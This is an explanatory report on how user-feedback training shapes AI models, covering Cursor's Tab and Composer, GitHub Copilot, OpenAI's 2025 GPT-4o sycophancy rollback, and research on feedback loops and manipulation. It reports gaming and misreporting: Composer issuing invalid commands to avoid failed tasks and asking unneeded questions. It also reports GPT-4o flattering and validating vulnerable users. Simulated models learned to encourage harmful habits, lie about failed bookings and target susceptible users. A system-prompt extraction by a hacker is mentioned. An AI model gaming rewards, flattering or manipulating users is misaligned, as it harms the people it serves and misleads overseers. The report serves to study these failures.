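Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, described the training of Tab, the feature that predicts a programmer's next change and shows it as a suggestion. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. The difficulty is knowing when to stay silent, because wrong suggestions interrupt people. In a simplified version of Cursor's reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a suggestion has probability p of being accepted, the expected reward for showing it is

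0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so it pays to show a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also takes account of the suggestion's size and of further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

Cursor trained Tab in cycles of about two hours, each time releasing a new version to users, collecting their responses and updating the model. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the number of opportunities stayed the same, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) but were interrupted less often. For example, if they had previously accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions and rejected 70, they would now accept about 30 and reject 49.

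Acceptance is still a momentary reaction, and other companies have found that it can be misleading. GitHub first optimised its coding assistant, Copilot, to maximise its acceptance rate, but later realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions, according to GitHub's *The road to better completions*. It began to count the characters that programmers accepted and then kept. An early round of reinforcement learning then produced longer suggestions padded with unnecessary comments, so GitHub added a penalty for them. Programmers accepted and kept 20% more characters from the finished model, and its acceptance rate was 12% higher.

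Cursor extended its method to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks by reading files, running commands and editing code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reports that Cursor could release a new version as often as every five hours, after checking it for serious regressions. In an A/B test, the share of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These gains are modest, and the team gives no margins of error. The new version also responded 10.3% faster, which may itself have made users less irritable.

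Composer learned two ways to avoid bad rewards. At first, Cursor discarded examples in which Composer had issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it would probably fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Composer also began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because part of the reward depended on its edits and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The amount of editing would have fallen sharply if Cursor hadn't noticed and changed the reward.

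Meta's thumbs-up model had the opposite fault, discouraging clarifying questions because users rarely clicked on them. Both problems came from how the developer scored turns that got no user feedback. A score of zero for showing nothing is useful in Tab, where that is often the right choice, but a similar zero in Composer let the model avoid hard work.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with when real people are trying to get work done, because each attempt shows up as a bug that the company can fix. This is plausible for failures that users notice, such as code that doesn't run. But Cursor caught the excessive questions by monitoring how often Composer edited code, and code with a hidden security flaw would earn a good reward if a programmer accepted and kept it. Reward hacking is also a risk in training without user signals. Cursor trained a later model,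 Composer 2.5, on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as its predecessor and warned that this had made reward hacking more likely, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026).

Waiting longer before judging an edit makes the signal more informative. Cursor also evaluates its coding agents by "Keep Rate", the fraction of their code that remains after fixed periods, and uses a language model to interpret users' replies. Code may survive because nobody has checked it, or disappear because a project changed direction, but Keep Rate detects some cases where users later regret accepting an edit, which an immediate click would miss.

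A training signal tied to finished work can still come disproportionately from heavy users. Cursor reported in 2026 that its most engaged 10% of users accounted for nearly two-thirds of all tokens over four weeks. Cursor does not say how much each user contributes to training, but if it sampled interactions in proportion to tokens, this tenth of its users would supply nearly two-thirds of the training signal. Whether this would harm other programmers depends on how far their needs differ from those of heavy users. Working code is useful to almost everyone, but people disagree about things like how much an agent should change without asking. Jackson and colleagues see differences between groups as an opportunity, and are exploring versions of Composer tailored to particular organisations or kinds of work.

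## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, praise bad ideas and agree with users far too readily. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and traced the problem partly to users' ratings. User feedback is less likely to catch flattery than code that doesn't run, because the person being flattered may click thumbs-up. OpenAI did not say which users had supplied the ratings.

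### From release to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on April 24 and finished the next day. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, announced on X that it had improved the model's intelligence and personality. Users soon posted conversations in which ChatGPT called them geniuses. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes a user who jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it had potential.

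Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes one of the more serious reported cases. A user said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth.

These examples don't show how often ordinary users received such replies. People on X and Reddit were baiting the model into ridiculous answers, according to a Wall Street Journal story that To Vima reprinted in 2026. OpenAI's description is better evidence that the problem was general. The company says the model tried to please people by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions.

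OpenAI monitored early use and feedback for two days and by Sunday concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The system prompt may have contributed to the flattery. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have tricked the updated model into revealing its prompt, which told it to "match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking". OpenAI says that its Sunday change to the prompt removed much of the harm, but this doesn't show that the old prompt caused the problem, because an instruction can suppress a habit that a model learned in training. OpenAI also later replaced the model, and both of its explanations focus on training.

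### OpenAI's two explanations

OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on April 29. The company said it had adjusted the model's default personality to make it feel more intuitive, but had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. As a result, the model's replies were "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI promised to revise how it collected and used feedback to give long-term satisfaction heavy weight.

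The second explanation, on May 2, was more technical. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, fresher data and improvements to memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each may have helped make the model sycophantic once they were combined.

One of these changes added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believed the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It said that user feedback can sometimes favor more agreeable responses, "likely amplifying the shift we saw". This fits the bias towards flattery that Meta found in its own thumbs-up data. Memory also made sycophancy worse in some cases, although OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

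Changes that look harmless one at a time can cause trouble together. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the primary reward scores a plain answer 0.30 above a flattering one. The thumbs reward shifts the scores by 0.15 towards the flattering answer, and the memory and data changes shift them by 0.10 each. The plain answer stays ahead by at least 0.15 if OpenAI tests each change alone, but the flattering answer leads by 0.05 when all three are combined.

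OpenAI does not report retraining the model without the thumbs reward, which would show how much that change mattered. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams at OpenAI examined what went into the update and found that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI's own published account is more cautious.

The two explanations also leave it unclear how new this use of ratings was. In the first, OpenAI says it teaches its models partly through signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down, as though this were normal practice. In the second, it says the April update introduced the thumbs reward. Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, was surprised that OpenAI seemed not to have trained on the ratings in this way before, since it had been collecting them for a couple of years. Both statements can be true if OpenAI had previously used ratings less directly,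 for example to choose training examples.

### Why the review didn't stop the launch

Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously. They report that engineers made many versions of the update with slightly different recipes. OpenAI chose a handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, then gave them to some users in A/B tests. Four employees said that users preferred the responses of one version, which employees called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

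User approval therefore influenced both HH's training, through the reward, and its selection over other candidates. The A/B test was a poor check on the reward because the thumbs ratings and side-by-side choices that OpenAI compares in these tests capture much the same first reaction as the thumbs reward, so a model that had learned to please people would probably do well on them. OpenAI later acknowledged that its A/B tests lacked the right signals to show sycophancy in enough detail.

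OpenAI's offline tests, which measure a model's performance without live users, also generally looked good. But none of the tests it ran before a launch measured sycophancy, even though its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it. Its researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but the company had not made that work part of its launch process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

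Expert testers spend time talking to each new model before launch, and the two accounts of what they noticed differ. OpenAI says that some of them thought the model "felt" slightly off but were more concerned about changes in its tone and style, and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees told them that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

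The accounts may be compatible, since a team can discuss a problem in chat without recording it as a formal test result. But if the newspaper's account is right, OpenAI had a more specific warning than its explanation suggests.

OpenAI launched HH because users who had tried it responded well, and later called this "the wrong call". It promised to block launches over problems of behaviour and personality, even when the numbers look good, and to add tests for sycophancy. It also planned an optional "alpha" phase for some updates, in which people could volunteer to try a model early and give direct feedback. This might catch faults that a brief A/B test misses, but the volunteers would probably be unusually enthusiastic users, so it could give the most active people more influence over what OpenAI releases.

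### The version that came back

OpenAI said the restored version gave "more balanced" responses. It had released this version, which employees called GG, in late March. Altman had already posted that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality too "sycophant-y and annoying", as Engadget reported in *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025). Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that GG was among the updates he meant, and that OpenAI kept it to avoid losing the model's gains in math, science and coding. The Journal's reporters also say that GG remained sycophantic.

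The thumbs reward can therefore explain only part of GPT-4o's sycophancy. If OpenAI introduced that reward with the April update, as it said in its second explanation, GG must have become sycophantic for other reasons. The problem may have started even earlier, since in March Altman and other leaders received a wave of emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

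One possible cause is a different kind of user feedback. People involved in GPT-4o's training told the Journal that researchers showed users millions of pairs of slightly different answers to their own questions, then trained updates to the model on the users' choices. The same people credited GPT-4o with large increases in daily users in 2024 and 2025. In its second explanation, OpenAI mentions side-by-side comparisons only as a measure in A/B tests.

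Comparisons isolate the difference between two answers better than thumbs ratings do. But users still choose on a first reading, and a flattering answer may win for the same reason it earns a thumbs-up. The reporters don't say how OpenAI decided when to show a pair. If it showed them after a fixed share of messages, heavy users would have made far more of these choices than light users.

### Did heavy users cause it?

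OpenAI has not said that heavy users drove the feedback signal; that idea is an inference from how pooled ratings work. If heavy users gave a large share of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and liked flattery more than other people did, the reward would have overstated flattery's appeal. OpenAI's explanations don't address either condition, and users' ratings could have favored flattery even if neither were true.

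In the invented population described earlier, 20 heavy users supplied two-thirds of the ratings, and the flattering answer won with 73.6% approval to 53.3%, although most people preferred the plain one. Suppose that in a second population all users, heavy and light, approve of the flattering answer 73.6% of the time and the plain one 53.3% of the time. The pooled approval rates are identical, so a reward model trained on them would favor flattery just as strongly. Counting every user equally would make the plain answer win in the first population but change nothing in the second.

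The reported rise in daily returns is some evidence against the heavy-user explanation, at least for the decision to launch. People who already open ChatGPT every day can't come back on more days, so unless HH mainly stopped them from leaving, the rise must have come from people who used to skip days. HH's appeal therefore probably extended beyond the most devoted users. But the employees gave no figures, and people may have come back for HH's other improvements. The rise also doesn't show who gave the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI used to train the model.

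The A/B test provides less information about users' preferences. OpenAI says a small number of users took part, but not how many or how long the test ran. Even 1% of the service's 500 million weekly users would be 5 million people, enough for precise averages. If the test was much smaller and OpenAI counted every rating equally, a few heavy users could have noticeably affected the result, as they could have in Meta's test of hearts.

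The reaction after launch also complicates the heavy-user explanation. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that the A/B testers had liked HH but that OpenAI's "most vocal users hated it". People who post about a chatbot's personality probably use it more than most. If they are typical of heavy users, then heavy users disliked the flattery, and their ratings should have counted against it.

There are at least two ways to reconcile the test with the complaints. Flattery may please someone in one reply and irritate them by the twentieth, which would fit OpenAI's first explanation. Heavy users would then tire of it first, while many of their early clicks still favored it. Alternatively, the people who complained in public may have differed from those who clicked thumbs-up. Perhaps most users enjoyed HH or hardly noticed the change, and OpenAI withdrew it because a knowledgeable minority objected.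 OpenAI has not published HH's ratings from after its full release, so outsiders can't tell which account is right.

OpenAI justified the rollback by arguing that sycophancy breaks the company's rules for model behaviour and can be unsafe for people with mental health problems or those who rely on ChatGPT emotionally. That argument would hold even if most users had liked the update.

OpenAI could probably test the heavy-user explanation with data it already has. It evidently links ratings to accounts, since users can export a list of their own ratings. It would need to check how many of the ratings behind the April reward came from each user, whether it limited anyone's share, and whether heavy and light users approved of flattering answers to similar requests at different rates.

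With that data, OpenAI could also retrain the thumbs reward model, giving each user's ratings the same total weight, and use both reward models to score HH's and GG's answers to the same prompts. If only the original scored HH higher, the extra weight on heavy users' ratings would be a good explanation. If both did, ordinary users' momentary approval would be enough to explain HH's lead. Splitting the A/B results by how active people had been before the test would show which users' preferences had put HH ahead. None of this would show how much the ratings mattered compared with memory, the fresher data or the system prompt. To measure that, OpenAI would have to train versions of the update that each left out one change.

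### Return visits as a measure of success

Before 2023, OpenAI judged its products more by whether they impressed people than by how many used them. Nick Turley, who later became head of ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that hiring an audience measurement company in early 2023 was controversial inside OpenAI. By April 2025, the rate at which people came back daily or weekly had become an important measure.

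In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, published on August 4, 2025, just over three months after the rollback, OpenAI wrote that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people left having done what they came for. It also tracks whether people return each day, week or month, and treats this as evidence that they find ChatGPT useful. The company said it had changed how it used feedback and was improving how it measured long-term usefulness, instead of relying only on whether people liked an answer in the moment, but it did not describe the new method.

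Like Meta's measure of breadth, return visits do limit how much any one person can add to the total, whereas a pool of ratings has no such limit unless the developer sets one.

OpenAI presents daily return as a sign of usefulness, but people may come back because an answer saved them an hour of work or because they enjoy the praise. HH, the version OpenAI withdrew, reportedly won on daily return as well as on preference, which is awkward for the company's argument.

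On August 7, OpenAI launched GPT-5 as the new default. The model was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, and psychiatrists at Stanford found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health issues. Some users called it cold and said they felt as if they had lost a friend. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5, but after protests it restored it for paying subscribers within days.

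In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. According to four people with access to OpenAI's Slack, he wrote that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI could meet that goal by attracting new users or by getting existing users to return more often, and a warmer chatbot might help with both.

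OpenAI also began letting people choose between personalities such as "candid", "quirky" and "friendly". Someone who wants warmth can have it without changing the default for everyone else, though OpenAI must still decide how warm the default should be.

### The memo on "user signals"

On December 1, 2025, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. The memo called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and delayed other work, including advertising and AI agents, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). Google was the main rival. Altman told employees to improve the chatbot through "better use of user signals", according to Schechner, Jin and Hagey's *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (The Wall Street Journal, 2025).

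The reporters interpret this as a call to rely more on data that includes users' one-click feedback, as opposed to evaluations by professionals. They write that an internal shift towards such feedback had helped to make GPT-4o sycophantic, but had also considerably increased the number of daily active users. One person who had worked on the model called the increase a "wow" bump, rather than one that was small but statistically significant. According to the reporters, Altman thought that OpenAI had mitigated the worst effects and could now benefit from the approach.

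In the quoted five-word phrase, "user signals" could also cover complaints, regenerated answers or return visits, and "better use" could mean filtering the ratings more carefully. Tangermann, in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats* for Futurism, interprets the memo as a decision to increase engagement even if it makes the models more sycophantic. The reported wording doesn't establish that trade-off, but it shows that OpenAI still saw user data as a way to improve its product seven months after the rollback.

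In the memo, Altman also reportedly wrote that OpenAI "should be at the top of things like LM arena", a public leaderboard that ranks models by which of two answers users prefer. Pursuing a high rank there would reward the same kind of momentary choice that had favored HH, even if OpenAI never trained on the leaderboard's votes.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

GPT-4o remained available to paying subscribers until early 2026. On January 29, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove the model and several others from ChatGPT on February 13, explaining that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Business and education customers could keep using it in Custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for particular purposes, until April 3, according to an OpenAI help page.

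OpenAI's public reason for the decision was low use. People the company had briefed told the Journal another reason: officials had said in internal meetings that they found it hard to contain the model's potential for harm and preferred to move people to safer alternatives. By then, a California judge had consolidated 13 lawsuits involving ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, suffered mental breaks or, in at least one case, killed someone else.

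Many of the remaining users were distressed. One, a marketer in Arizona, said GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt. More than 20,000 people signed petitions. In February, a podcast host interviewing Altman said the live chat was receiving thousands of messages about the model. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported for Fortune, in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, that some users tried to build their own versions through OpenAI's service for developers, which still offered GPT-4o.

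The number of people that 0.1% represents depends on what OpenAI counted. Quiroz-Gutierrez applied the percentage to an estimated 100 million daily users and got about 100,000. The Journal suggested it could mean hundreds of thousands. If OpenAI meant a share of the 800 million weekly users that ChatGPT had in late 2025, the figure would be 800,000.

The 0.1% figure also understates how popular the model was among people who could use it. Only subscribers paying at least $20 a month had access, and they had to select GPT-4o from a submenu for every new chat. If one user in 20 paid that much, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with access. This is still a small minority, but subscribers bring in revenue, which gives OpenAI a separate reason to listen to them.

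The protesters influenced OpenAI mainly through posts and messages that executives read, rather than through ratings. OpenAI says it restored GPT-4o in August after hearing from "a subset of Plus and Pro users", who liked its conversational style and warmth, and that their feedback "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. A small group can therefore affect what everyone uses, and giving each user's clicks equal weight in training would not change this.

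The February 2026 protesters were probably committed users, since they chose an old model every day, although OpenAI has not published how many messages they sent. They wanted nearly the opposite of what the vocal critics of April 2025 had wanted. Those critics complained that ChatGPT flattered them, while the protesters complained that its replacement was cold. Treating heavy users as a group with one taste would miss this difference. The protesters' views also don't show what heavy users in general preferred in April 2025, because the people who preferred newer models had already switched by February 2026.

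### What OpenAI has said since

OpenAI gives little detail in its 2026 statements about how it uses ratings. Its terms still allow it to train on conversations that users rate, but do not specify whether thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contribute directly to the reward or how much weight they carry. In its statement on GPT-4o's retirement, OpenAI credits user feedback with shaping the newer models' personality but does not explain how.

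OpenAI also uses feedback to find hard cases on which to measure a model's accuracy. It reported that the new default model it introduced in May 2026 made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims in especially challenging conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). If heavy users flag more errors, this test will over-represent the subjects they ask about, but a model can't do better on it by flattering them.

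Government investigators may obtain more information. In June 2026, a coalition of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for records on subjects including user engagement and retention, its treatment of minors, and sycophancy, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). OpenAI said it took their concerns seriously and would engage constructively. In October, eight states sued the company, each in its own courts. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging in ways that encourage users to trust it, and that this can reinforce dangerous beliefs, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). No court has ruled on these claims.

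Records from such cases could show what OpenAI knew about HH before launch and how much HH's return rate influenced the decision. They would help settle the role of heavy users only if they also showed how many ratings each user gave and how OpenAI weighted them. Tech Times does not list either among the demands.

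## How training on feedback changes the users who give it

The A/B test that favored HH compared versions of GPT-4o over a limited period, among people who already used ChatGPT. Once a company releases a new version to everyone, the model starts to affect its own future ratings. An assistant that has stopped giving blunt answers, for example, no longer collects ratings of them. Some people leave, others get used to the new style, and the company trains the next version on feedback from whoever remains. Chen and colleagues describe the same cycle in recommender systems, where developers train a model on users' data and the model's suggestions then influence what users do.

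Researchers have studied these feedback loops for longer in recommenders than in chat assistants. Much of the evidence comes from mathematical models and simulations.

### Dissatisfied users leave

Someone who finds an assistant too gushing may click thumbs-down, or may stop using it and so stop rating it. The next reward model then learns from the ratings of fewer such people, and the assistant moves closer to the taste of those who stayed. This may drive away more of the people who dislike its style.

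If a fifth of the 980 light users in the invented population quit, the 20 heavy users' share of ratings rises from 67% to 72%, even though nobody's taste has changed. The effect on the scores depends on which light users quit. The table compares what happens when 196 light users quit at random with what happens when the 196 who quit all liked the plain answer and disliked the flattering one.

| | Nobody leaves | Random light users leave | Light users who dislike flattery leave |
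|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users' share of ratings | 67% | 72% | 72% |
| Flattering answer, average per message | 73.6% | 75.9% | 78.7% |
| Plain answer, average per message | 53.3% | 52.8% | 50.0% |
| Flattering answer, average per user | 41.0% | 41.2% | 51.0% |
| Plain answer, average per user | 59.8% | 59.8% | 50.0% |

When users leave at random, the feedback changes little. But if the users who dislike flattery leave, the flattering answer comes out ahead even when the developer counts every user equally, because per-user weighting only covers the users who remain.

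The developer would also see the flattering answer's approval rise from 73.6% to 78.7% and might conclude that users liked it more than before. *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (2019) makes a similar point about accuracy. When a badly served group shrinks, it counts for less in the overall average, which can then improve while service to that group gets worse.

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, worked out when this process runs away. They divide users into groups and assume that people are more likely to leave when the model makes more errors for them. For each group,

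users next round = users this round × share who stay + newcomers

Suppose 98 light users join the invented assistant every month and 10% of light users leave. Their number holds steady at 980. If a worse service raises the monthly departure rate to 12.5%, the number falls towards 784, a loss of a fifth. The group is only 2.5% smaller after the first month, and it takes about five months to fall halfway to 784.

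In one of Hashimoto and colleagues' examples, two groups start out the same size and a model is equally accurate for both. Random fluctuations then leave one group with slightly fewer users. The retrained model favours the larger group, more people leave the smaller one, and after 500 rounds almost nobody from it remains.

In another example, half the users want the answer to be −1 and half want +1, but the model must give everyone the same number. An assistant with a single default answer length is in a similar position if half its users want short answers and half want long ones. Zero is the fair compromise, but if the chance that a user stays is e^(−squared error), any small imbalance eventually tips the model towards one group's answer.

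This instability depends on how strongly the quality of the answers affects people's decisions to stay. If most people come and go for other reasons, newcomers keep replenishing both groups and the compromise can last. The process also favours whichever group the model serves better, which need not be the heavy users. If four of the 20 heavy users in the invented population quit instead, the heavy users' share of ratings falls from 67% to 62%, a slightly bigger shift than losing 196 light users causes.

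Short A/B tests can also mislead a developer when users leave slowly. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (Ma, 2024) models a recommender whose users arrive and leave over time. In one simulation, a new algorithm raises the quality of suggestions from 25% to 44% for the half of new users the system had served badly, and lowers it from 75% to 70% for the other half.

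By Ma's formulas, a test lasting one period shows average quality rising from 62.5% to 63.7% and the share of users who leave falling from 14.1% to 13.6%. But the well-served half of newcomers stay longer, so they make up three-quarters of the users, and they gradually leave under the new algorithm. In the long run, average quality settles at 61.1% and the system has 3.5% fewer users than before. The number of users stays above its old level until the seventh period, so even a fairly long test could lead to choosing the wrong version.

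Ma suggests that Netflix would take a long time to settle because it bills monthly, and the same should apply to chat assistant subscriptions. Ma also notes that a developer has to train each new model on data from the users who stayed with the old one.

*Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) shows that the gap in retention between groups can keep widening even when the model has to meet a standard fairness rule in each round. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) describes a loop in which the current mix of users influences who joins next. In its recommender example, the user base becomes lopsided even though neither group starts at a disadvantage.

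There is less evidence from real people. *Correcting the User Feedback-Loop Bias for Recommendation Systems* (2021) notes that earlier work had mostly shown the bias in simulation, and reports finding it in real recommender data. Hashimoto and colleagues tested a text-autocomplete system with crowdworkers and found that the gap widened less under a training method designed to protect the worst-served group than under ordinary training. These results make the process plausible for chat assistants, but they don't show that it causes light users to leave at a higher rate.

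### Users' preferences change

An assistant can also change its ratings by changing what its users like, even if none of them leave. Someone who wants frank comments on their writing but gets constant praise may come to expect praise and resent criticism after some months. They then rate flattering replies more highly, and the next reward model learns to favor them.

Suppose the 20 heavy users in the invented population began with the same taste as the light users and came to like flattery through daily use. The pooled score for flattery would rise from 40% to 73.6%, while the score for the alternative would fall from 60% to 53.3%, so flattery would win. The final ratings would look the same if the heavy users had always liked flattery. A developer would need to follow the same people over time to tell which had happened. Hicke and Tomlinson did this for Copilot and found that individuals'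 topics and ways of writing changed little, but they did not measure which answers people approved of.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask what a developer should train for if people's preferences can change. They replace the single fixed reward function, R, that standard training assumes with a family of functions, R_θ, where θ is the person's current state of mind, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change θ, so the same person may score the same action differently at different times.

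In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first Bob scores the theories at −100. Seeing them turns him into a believer, and from then on he scores them at +100. If the developer adds up the scores Bob gives at each moment, the total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three, and it keeps rising. Training on the total therefore favours converting him. The original Bob would never want to see the theories, even if he became a believer, while the converted Bob would always want to see them.

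The numbers don't determine whether Bob's original or changed preferences should count. The same numbers could describe a student who dreads piano practice and comes to love it, which few people would object to. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same mathematics can make the influence look desirable. Developers therefore have to judge which changes are legitimate, and they can't do that from the ratings.

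Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible training objectives and find that each one either encourages influence that people may not want or is too cautious to be of much use.

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Favours changing people so that they are easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores any earlier objections |
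| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can hold people to preferences they would have outgrown |
| Natural shifts reward | What the person's would have been without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve beyond that |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the AI must not alter how their preferences develop | May leave the AI doing almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person's at each moment, looking one step ahead | Can still favour quick influence, and makes the AI less capable |
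| Privileged reward | One set of preferences that the developer considers correct | The developer has to choose the set |
| ParetoUD | Every version of the person must find the AI at least as good as having none | Often permits only inaction |

An assistant that follows a person's original preferences can still change them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant that serves this ambition will encourage him to write. After becoming a poet, he dislikes it, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because he originally wanted to be one.

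Training for the short term doesn't solve the problem either. A system that optimises only one step ahead cannot carry out slow manipulation, but it may learn to use clickbait, which attracts clicks but erodes trust over time. Carroll and colleagues say that YouTube explored optimising over longer periods partly for this reason. But they prove, for a simple class of cases, that if influencing someone leads to a high enough average reward afterwards, a system that maximises real-time reward over a long enough period will always influence them.

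They liken the usual training on human comparisons to final reward, because people judge an answer after reading it. Users also click thumbs-up after reading a reply, when it may already have flattered or persuaded them.

Carroll and colleagues rely on toy examples in which everyone's possible preferences are known in advance, and they call for work with real human data. Three of the objectives (natural shifts reward, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD) also need a clear definition of what would happen without the AI, which is hard to give for an assistant that people consult every day. Carroll and colleagues show that no objective on the list works in every case, but not how often the bad cases occur, and some objectives may do well enough in a particular product. They are cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without having solved this problem.

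### The model treats susceptible users differently

An assistant may not need to change its users if it can recognise the ones whose approval is easiest to win. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this in simulation, starting with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that already had safety training. In each round, the model replied to simulated users in situations that another language model had written. A language model also played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The top sixteenth of conversations were thumbs-up examples and the bottom sixteenth were thumbs-down examples. The researchers trained the model on both and began the next round with the updated version.

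The researchers built four settings, with about 128,000 starting situations in all. Each conversation had only one or two exchanges, and at first every simulated user gave feedback that the model could exploit.

| Setting | The simulated user | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Wants support for a harmful habit, such as gambling | To encourage the habit |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool has failed without the user seeing | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
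| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals their views | To agree strongly, however extreme the views |

These habits appeared within a few rounds. Williams and colleagues also found them when they trained Google's open Gemma 2 models, at sizes up to 27 billion parameters.

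Most real people wouldn't reward a therapist for encouraging a gambling habit, so in the therapy setting Williams and colleagues made only some users susceptible. Their descriptions implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, while the other users were independent. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in those users and gave the rest appropriate advice.

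The model could learn to give harmful replies to susceptible users because it could tell them apart from everyone else. If it had to treat everyone alike, a harmful reply would win approval from the 2% of users who are susceptible and lose it from the other 98%, so it would raise average approval only if the gain per susceptible user were more than 49 times the loss per other user. Once the model recognises susceptible users, it can give harmful replies only to them, and any gain in their approval is enough. Counting every user equally doesn't prevent this, because the model no longer has to trade one group's approval against the other's.

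The way the researchers chose training examples may also have helped. Only the best-rated sixteenth of conversations counted as positive, so 2% of users could supply up to 32% of the positive examples if they gave very high ratings. Real thumbs data could have a similar bias if people mostly click when they feel strongly.

The model learned to tell which users were susceptible even when nothing explicitly described them as gullible. In one version, the descriptions differed only in that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to use the colour, and did so faster than it had learned to tell users apart in the original version. In another version, both kinds of user started with identical messages, so the model could only tell them apart during the conversation. With equal numbers of each, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and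 20% of those with the others.

A model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can only exploit weaknesses that annotators share. It can adapt to an individual user, though, because it has the conversation and sometimes a memory of earlier ones. The harm could therefore be greatest for people who have told an assistant the most about themselves. These people are probably often heavy users.

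Williams and colleagues did not vary how much each user talked. If susceptible people talked to an assistant as much as the heavy users in the invented population do, the assistant would have far more examples to learn from about how to please them. But the study doesn't show whether heavy users are more likely than others to be susceptible.

### Safeguards and tests that failed

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harm by mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data. This didn't help much, even when they made up 75% of the data. They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. This often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions of the filter they tried was clearly best.

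In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from lying about failed bookings. Instead, it learned to discourage users from booking, which is harder to notice. For example, it asked whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed much of the harmful material, but the model could still learn harmful habits from borderline conversations that passed the filter.

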